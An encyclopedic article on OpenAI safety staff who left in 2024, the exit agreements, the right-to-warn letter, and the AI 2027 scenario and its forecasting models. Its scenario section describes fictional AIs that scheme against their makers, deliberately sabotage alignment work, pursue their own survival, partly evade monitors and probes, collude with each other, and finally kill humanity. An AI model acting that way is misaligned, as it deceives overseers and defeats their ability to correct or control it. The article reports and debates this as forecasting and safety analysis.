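# Former OpenAI safety staff in forecasting, advocacy and independent research

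## Who left OpenAI's safety and governance teams, and what they could say afterwards

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter's account of the company's 2024 staff departures.

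A company that expected to build such a system needed people to work out how to control it, and what governments and the company itself should do about it. Many of those people left during 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder, went to the rival company Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, started his own company, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The researcher Todor Markov also joined Anthropic and later, according to Fortune (2025), contributed to a court brief by former OpenAI employees. Others, including William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, chose to work from outside the AI companies.

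In their work, alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and an AI that pursues other goals is misaligned. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, which puts it well beyond AGI. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone such as AGI or superintelligence.

### What the teams did

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The two wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the usual way of aligning AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would not work on it. In this method, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. It depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they cannot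 reliably do for a system much more intelligent than they are.

Sutskever and Leike proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, give it vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence. To provide a training signal on tasks too hard for people to judge, they would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, a technique known as scalable oversight. They would then check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether these checks caught them. They set a four-year deadline, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

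Posting on a forum as William_S, Saunders recalled that at OpenAI he helped develop language models that spot mistakes in other models' output, then worked on a method for using one model to explain features inside another. He eventually managed four people, and they released an open-source tool for inspecting a model's internal workings.

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had pledged. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed that the team received far less than 20%. Because the pledge could have been back-loaded, it is hard to say that OpenAI had broken it after ten months.

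Governance staff worked on what companies and states should do as AI systems grew more capable. Kokotajlo told the reporter Sharon Goldman that the plan "as of 2022" was for companies to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about how to react when a system crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, also reported that he was disappointed when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, and that he called this opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

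Brundage led Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for faults, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests and are published alongside it. In his last role, he advised executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI was to manage increasingly powerful AI systems. He also thought about how prepared the rest of the world was to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. Campbell, who worked closely with him, worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience.

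OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving, and its AGI Readiness team in October, when Brundage left. Both times it moved the remaining staff to other teams, where some of the work continued.

### Six departures and the reasons given

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. His forum post gave the date and a list of his projects, and when readers asked why he had left and why he was posting, he replied "No comment." Some guessed that an agreement with OpenAI prevented him from saying more. In August, he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that they had resigned because they had lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly.

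Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024. On his page at LessWrong, a forum central to the AI safety debate, he wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Gizmodo reproduced the line in *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He told Goldman that his doubts began before November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats in that episode, which he said "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what staff could publish. He did not regret joining OpenAI but wished he had left sooner.

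Brundage, who left in October 2024 after six years, also complained about limits on publishing, though much more gently. He wrote that so many people now examined OpenAI's output from so many angles that he could not publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's, but for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, and he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to tell them. He declined to rank these reasons.

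Miles Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He also recommended the company as a place to work. The Obsolete Newsletter speculated that his polite account left out harsher reasons for leaving, citing OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company and the possibility that its executives had stopped listening to him, though Brundage told colleagues that OpenAI had offered to support his independent work.

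Brundage's post may help explain why former staff took up forecasting. He had once argued that working out timelines was not necessarily the best use of people's effort, because many good policies do not depend on the exact date. By 2024 he had changed his mind. He now thought that most policymakers act only when they believe a matter is urgent, so someone has to show credibly that it is. He expected people to listen more readily to someone outside the industry, since they often dismissed such claims from companies as hype.

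Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned in November 2024. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote to colleagues, in a message that Data Center Dynamics quoted. He had unanswered questions about the events of the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. He had also come to think that helping AGI "go well", especially by preventing existential risks, is much harder than helping to build it. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* also quotes friendlier parts of the message, where he wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI and planned "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment.

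Campbell left soon afterwards, having spent almost three and a half years at OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, she had led the Policy Frontiers team and tied her decision directly to Brundage's departure and the end of AGI Readiness. Changes over the previous year had unsettled her, but the practical problem was that she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her kind of policy research.

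Adler also left in late 2024, after four years, but announced it only in January 2025. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches and for longer-term systems. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his announcement, in which he said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He criticised the competition among companies rather than OpenAI in particular. A company that wants to be responsible, he argued, still has to reckon with rivals that cut corners to catch up, so they all speed up.

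| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Work since leaving, or plan at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher and manager | February 2024 | Testified in the US Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, and became its executive director |
| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness; before that, Head of Policy Research | October 2024 | Independent policy research and advocacy; founded an institute |
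| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November 2024 | Independent work on the theory of agency; political essays and fiction |
| Rosie Campbell | Head of the Policy Frontiers team | Late 2024 | Planned a break, then work on gaps in AI safety and policy |
| Steven Adler | Safety lead | Late 2024 | Public criticism of the race to AGI |

The only figure for how many people left comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he counted. OpenAI did not give Goldman a figure. The Obsolete Newsletter later reported the estimate as "more than half" gone, but 14 out of 30 is slightly under half. Kokotajlo thought the people who left were "sort of individually giving up", and said he could not speak for all of their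 reasons.

Whether the loss mattered depends on what one thinks of the research. Goldman noted that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the danger to humanity overhyped and AGI still decades away. But she also pointed out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective methods for controlling existing chatbots, which gives even a sceptic a reason to want them around.

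### How the exit agreement worked

Saunders's "No comment" makes more sense in light of the papers OpenAI gave departing staff. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed them in May 2024, first in outline and then with the documents themselves.

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which often makes up more than half of their expected compensation. The equity vests on a schedule, and staff assume that it is theirs once it has vested. When they left, however, they received a general release to sign. It contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, with no end date. According to the part of Piper's first report that Futurism quoted, even acknowledging that the agreement existed counted as a breach of it. An accompanying letter required anyone with vested units to sign within 60 days in order to keep them. Employees therefore got nothing new in exchange for their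 silence, only equity they had already earned.

In practice, the papers expired after seven days in two cases that Vox reviewed, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused to sign the first version and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, warning that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would still own his shares but might never be able to sell them.

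Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that 80,000 Hours, in its interview with him, described as worth millions of dollars. The shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, though he still had a duty of confidentiality. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, the practice came to light because he refused to sign and shared the details with Piper.

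Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Piper then obtained the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The documents were dated 10 April 2023 and had Altman's signature. They contained the 60-day rule and let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". The signature does not prove that Altman knew about the provision, since he may have signed without reading closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted his account.

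On 23 May OpenAI told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". Those terms cover people who never signed, so under them Kokotajlo kept the shares he had been prepared to lose. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and to release former staff from existing ones unless the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported the release of "a majority" of past employees, not all of them.

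It remained unclear whether all former employees could take part in tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to not excluding anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

### The "right to warn" letter

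On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, a group of current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower law gives employees little help because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks involve nothing illegal.

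They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by obstructing a person's vested economic benefits.
2. Staff and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports a culture of open criticism in which they may also go to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
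4. The company does not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most contentious, since it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information needlessly, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to keep the freedom to go to the public.

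Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI, signed by name, while four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known academics in AI, endorsed the letter.

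OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record", Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. In August a spokesperson repeated the phrase in a statement to Goldman, adding that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial and that the company would keep engaging with governments and civil society. OpenAI did not commit to the principles in either reply. It had already conceded much of the first principle in May, when it gave up the standard non-disparagement clause and the threat to cancel equity. A week before the letter, it had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, though VentureBeat noted that many of the members came from OpenAI's own board.

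## AI 2027: how the scenario was made and what it describes

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario forecast, a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future with claims specific enough for readers to check later. The five authors published it online on 3 April 2025, about a year after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. In the scenario, an American company automates AI research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a small number of people keep control of it.

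### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. It is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, formerly called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. The project dates from 2024. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the scenario's five authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo founded it after his break with OpenAI in the middle of that year. The group released *AI 2027*, its first major publication, in 2025, which is sometimes wrongly given as the founding year.

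AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists five staff at launch: Kokotajlo; Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips; and Jonas Vollmer, who ran operations and communications. Alexander was a volunteer. Vollmer also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that had invested early in Anthropic, which gave him a tie to a company that would profit from the very fast AI progress the group was forecasting. He is no longer on the staff list, which now also includes a managing director, a chief of staff and another forecaster, Brendan Halstead.

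The AI Futures Project gets its money mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, and from one major individual donor. In 2025 it asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep working until the end of 2026 and hire up to five people. By September it had received $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, which covered most of the funding it sought.

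### The essay it continued

*AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 looks like*, an essay Kokotajlo (2021) posted on LessWrong in August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He worked in this order because most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events are not arranged to reach an ending.

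In the essay, chatbots in 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic. Hype peaks in 2023, when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and fades in 2024 as the promised applications fail to arrive. By then the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs in a fight over chips, and governments and political campaigns use language models for propaganda. In 2025, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer. AI assistants finally do useful economic work in 2026, while the internet splits into territories with their own censorship and propaganda.

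Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from the essay's forecast. He asked anyone who held this against him to show an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021. In 2025, Alexander thought the essay was a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed it, except for the predicted wave of AI propaganda, which he said had not come.

In the essay's opening paragraph, Kokotajlo said he meant to keep writing until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", but no sequel appeared for almost four years. Alexander attributed the gap to OpenAI, which hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay and limited what he could say in public. Kokotajlo himself wrote that he "chickened out", in the introduction that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there along with much of the scenario. Both explanations may be true, but OpenAI's limits cannot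 explain the delay in the year before he joined.

### How the authors wrote it

Lifland described the work in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and the three of them worked on it for about nine more months. Dean handled chips and security part-time. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

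AI 2027 used the same method as the 2021 essay, with more people and more rounds. The team started from the present and wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote about the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They reached the race ending, in which the AI takes over.

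The team wrote the hopeful branch afterwards, from roughly the same premises, and found it harder. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a version in which the world pauses long enough to solve alignment even if the problem is very difficult, but they could not make the geopolitics of a long pause seem realistic. In the published ending, a delay of a few months is enough, and Lifland accepted that this requires luck.

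The AI 2027 team ran tabletop exercises to test its ideas about how governments and companies would react. In each four-hour game, eight to fourteen players take roles such as the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company, and each tries to do what that actor would really do. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. All the games involve cyberattacks, some involve an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

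Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's front page that it was informed by about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On the same site, the AI Futures Project says that "more than a dozen" exercises informed the scenario, that it has run over 30 in all, and that hundreds of people reviewed the text. The group kept running exercises after publication, which may explain some of the difference, but not the different reviewer counts. The reviewers it thanks by name include Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler, as well as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, so being thanked does not imply agreement.

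Every exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has already built an AI that codes better than any human and China has already stolen it. The players could therefore explore what people might do with such an AI, but not whether or when it would exist. The authors chose this starting point because it was the last moment in the scenario that felt to them anything like a robust prediction.

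AI 2027 has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the stretch from automated AI research to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Lifland said that the story mostly came before the calculation of its dates. The forecast of computing power was made early and went more or less directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a great deal of rewriting. They served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning, though they also helped to space out the milestones. The dates in the story therefore began as the authors' judgement, and the models offer partial support for them after the fact.

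### The story up to September 2027

AI 2027 uses a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and uses each to speed up work on the next.

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but it covers only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress by only about five times.

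| When it appears | System | Multiplier | Alignment, in the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | 1.5 in early 2026 | Often flatters people; lies in a few staged tests |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not working against its makers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | Misaligned and scheming against its makers |

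The story opens in mid-2025 with agents that can order a burrito or change a company's code but often bungle the job. OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, when its leadership starts merging the country's AI researchers into a collective led by a company called DeepCent and sends most new chips to a site at a nuclear power station. Late that year OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1, which throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

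In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Its safety team finds that the system could probably hack into other servers, copy itself there and evade detection, although this does not show that it would try to. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Using an insider's login, the thieves copy 4% of the file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough that the traffic does not stand out, and finish in under two hours. The United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

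In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to produce two advances that make Agent-3 possible:

- **Neuralese.** Current models reason at length by writing text and reading it back, so people can follow much of what they are doing. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal numerical states back into itself. This may carry over a thousand times more information at each step, but people cannot read it.
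- **Iterated distillation and amplification.** OpenBrain lets a model spend far more computation than usual on a problem and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. The technique had long worked for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, models have become good enough judges to apply it to vaguer tasks.

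AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as a superhuman coder, able to do the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 estimates are equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments still need chips and each extra coder adds less than the last.

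By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. The public dislikes the company more than ever. In August the White House makes plans to seize rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, and asks the Pentagon how it would attack data centres in China. China is losing the AI race and makes overtures about arms control, but they lead to no agreement.

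Agent-4 arrives in September. It runs as 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about fifty times as fast. It is also the first system in the story that works against its makers. AI 2027 attributes this to Agent-4's training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions the process could not tell an honest answer from one that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ends up pursuing, roughly, more AI research, more influence and its own survival. It does its assigned work well, because poor work would draw attention, while it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

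OpenBrain first suspects Agent-4 when Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to spoil the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and none of this amounts to proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would put OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent at risk.

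### The vote and the two endings

OpenBrain at first decides to carry on. In Lifland's retelling on AXRP, someone then resigns and leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of government and company representatives votes on whether to slow down. The story splits at this vote.

In the race ending, the committee lets the work continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027. Lifland regards that as the point of no return, although people notice little wrong for two more years. In 2028 the AIs start to transform industry. Robots build factories that build more robots, in special zones where the American and Chinese governments let the AIs do as they like. The two countries also agree to end their race. Each side's AI helps to design a common successor that will pursue the aims of both, on new chips that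 can run nothing else. Both AIs are misaligned, so the agreement is really between them, though it looks like a triumph of diplomacy. In 2030, once they can manage without people, the AIs release a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its staff have only a few months to check the new method and cannot be sure it works, but it does. The rest resembles the other ending, including a deal with China, whose AI is misaligned, except that the American AI is aligned. Alexander had reservations even about success, writing that if someone aligns the AI, power by default goes to a few dozen technology magnates and officials of the US executive branch. He thought they would be too divided to form a crushing dictatorship, but that the result would be close to "technofeudalism".

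### What the authors believed and what they made up

Lifland said the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions: when AI takes off, whether it is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They also had to fill in many details they knew were improbable, such as Agent-4's goals. They listed hypotheses, chose one and wrote it into the plot, and Lifland recalled giving it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The type of contract between OpenBrain and the Pentagon was also chosen to make the scenario concrete, according to a footnote.

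The killing of humanity is less of a forecast than many readers probably think. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at under 50%, and said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thought such an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. The authors did not feel strongly about the two-year wait before the AIs strike, but they were much more confident that people would have lost control by then.

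When AI 2027 was published, its forecasting model gave 2028 as the median for the superhuman coder, meaning an even chance that it would arrive by then. The single most likely year was 2027, but the median was later because the model also included many later years, each unlikely, whose probabilities add up. The authors' own medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, all later than the story's date of March 2027.

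According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as the fast end of what they expected, at around the 80th percentile. AI 2027 also warned that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that the leap during 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower.

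A careful reader could have learned all of this in April 2025, but not from the title. In November, AI 2027 added a front-page note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their median estimates were later.

### Reception

The AI Futures Project counted about a million unique visitors to the site in 2025. The scenario was also covered in the *New York Times* and in a long interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Bengio recommended the scenario on the site's front page, while stressing that nobody has a crystal ball. The group also reported favourable reactions from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with much of it. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the "right to warn" letter, made a small donation to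 the project. He wrote that events in the scenario moved substantially faster than he predicted, but that he found it "scarily plausible" and it had made him think about whether an AI would try to align its successor.

Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), an article about the group's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. This is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it doesn't show that Vance believed the forecast or acted on it.

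Lifland was less satisfied with what people did with the scenario. The project had offered $100 for finding any error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The alternatives people sent in were less exciting than the team had hoped. One of the better-developed variants, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog. In it, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind, which seemed a better match for the industry at the start of 2026 than a single dominant company.

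### Objections to the form

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. If a plot has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of the whole plot is about 11%. A reader who finds each step believable may easily conclude that the ending is probable.

Lifland called the scenario's specificity a trade-off, because vague claims are more often true, but specific ones give other people something to disagree with, and writing them down reveals gaps in one's own thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war, which is impossible to do accurately, and noted that the American military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. They wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think they were too confident in either.

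This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it only partly answers the worry about how people read them. Lifland also said that one reason for choosing a story was that it was more compelling than an abstract argument and made the danger feel "more pressing or real". Critics distrust the same quality that won the scenario its audience. He conceded that the name led many people to fix on the year 2027, more than the authors had expected.

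Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with the worldview behind the scenario. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and argue that such technologies take decades to transform economies, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they can make much use of them.

Slow adoption of AI in the wider economy is weak evidence against the 2027 part of the scenario, because almost everything important that year happens inside one company. The company uses its best systems for months before any customer sees them, so it does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to change their habits. The AI Futures Project considers underestimating this internal use a common mistake. By its own account, AI 2027 also allows for bottlenecks in research itself, which is why Agent-4's enormous workforce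 speeds up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold. Slow adoption is much stronger evidence against the 2028 and 2029 part, in which robots rebuild industry in about two years, a pace that requires both governments to suspend the normal rules. Lifland has since lengthened his median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence to two years, and he thinks ten or more is plausible.

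Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned why Agent-4 can align Agent-5 to itself at more or less the first attempt when human researchers fail to align Agent-4. If alignment is so hard for people, he argued, it should be hard for an AI too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties were related, and pointed out that Agent-4 deliberately holds back some research to give itself more time. His main reply was that Agent-4 puts far more thinking into the problem than people did, which he guessed was at least a thousand times as much after adjusting for quality. He also suggested, less firmly, that an AI may find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people find it to instil new ones. The race ending depends on Agent-4 controlling its successor, because otherwise the AIs would still have been misaligned but might not have shared a plan.

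## The models behind the AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027* came with two forecasting models. The timelines model estimated when AI would take over coding at the leading AI company, and the takeoff model estimated how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replaced both with a single model in December 2025, and in August 2026 it added new ways to set that model's most important parameter. Every version takes a measured trend in what AI can do, estimates how far the trend must continue before AI can replace human programmers, and adjusts for AI's help with its own development.

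### The superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the "superhuman coder" would arrive. By their definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment, but not deciding which experiment to run.

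One of their two methods, "time-horizon extension", extrapolates a trend recently reported by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

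They disagreed widely about how long the horizon had to be. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought the AI would need a horizon of six months on real work timed against the best engineers, which he converted to ten years on METR's tasks using METR's timing method. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They counted a year as 2,000 working hours. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months each. Reaching Jurkovic's target of 250 hours takes ten doublings, or 45 months. The disagreement about the threshold therefore changes the forecast by more than two years, before any other assumption is applied. They then added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released, and shortened the remaining time because AI would speed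 up research along the way.

Their other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks on which METR had also scored human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores. In 2026, the curve reached the score they expected the best human to get. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap.

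| What the AI still has to master | Lifland's median, in months |
|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 |
| Working without tests or other feedback | 6 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 |

These add up to about three and a half years, which AI's help with research would shorten. Lifland trusted this method more because it represents the difficulties directly rather than through a single very long horizon. But the forecasters themselves said that only the rows for task length and for speed and cost had much data behind them. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who filled in the same table, thought that getting AI to work without feedback would take 18 months by itself.

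With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon-extension method gave a median of August 2027 and the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave December 2028. FutureSearch's version of the second method gave 2032.

### From coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model starts where the timelines model ends. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI help, then divides that time by the scenario's progress multiplier. It repeats this for each level up to superintelligence.

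AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* put the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a "superintelligent" one, vastly better than any human at AI research, at 19 years of human work. It assumed that AI would speed up this work 25-fold at the start of the gap and 250-fold at the end. At a constant 25-fold speedup, the work would take nine months. If the speedup rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, the work takes about three and a half months, close to the four months between the forecast's median dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027.

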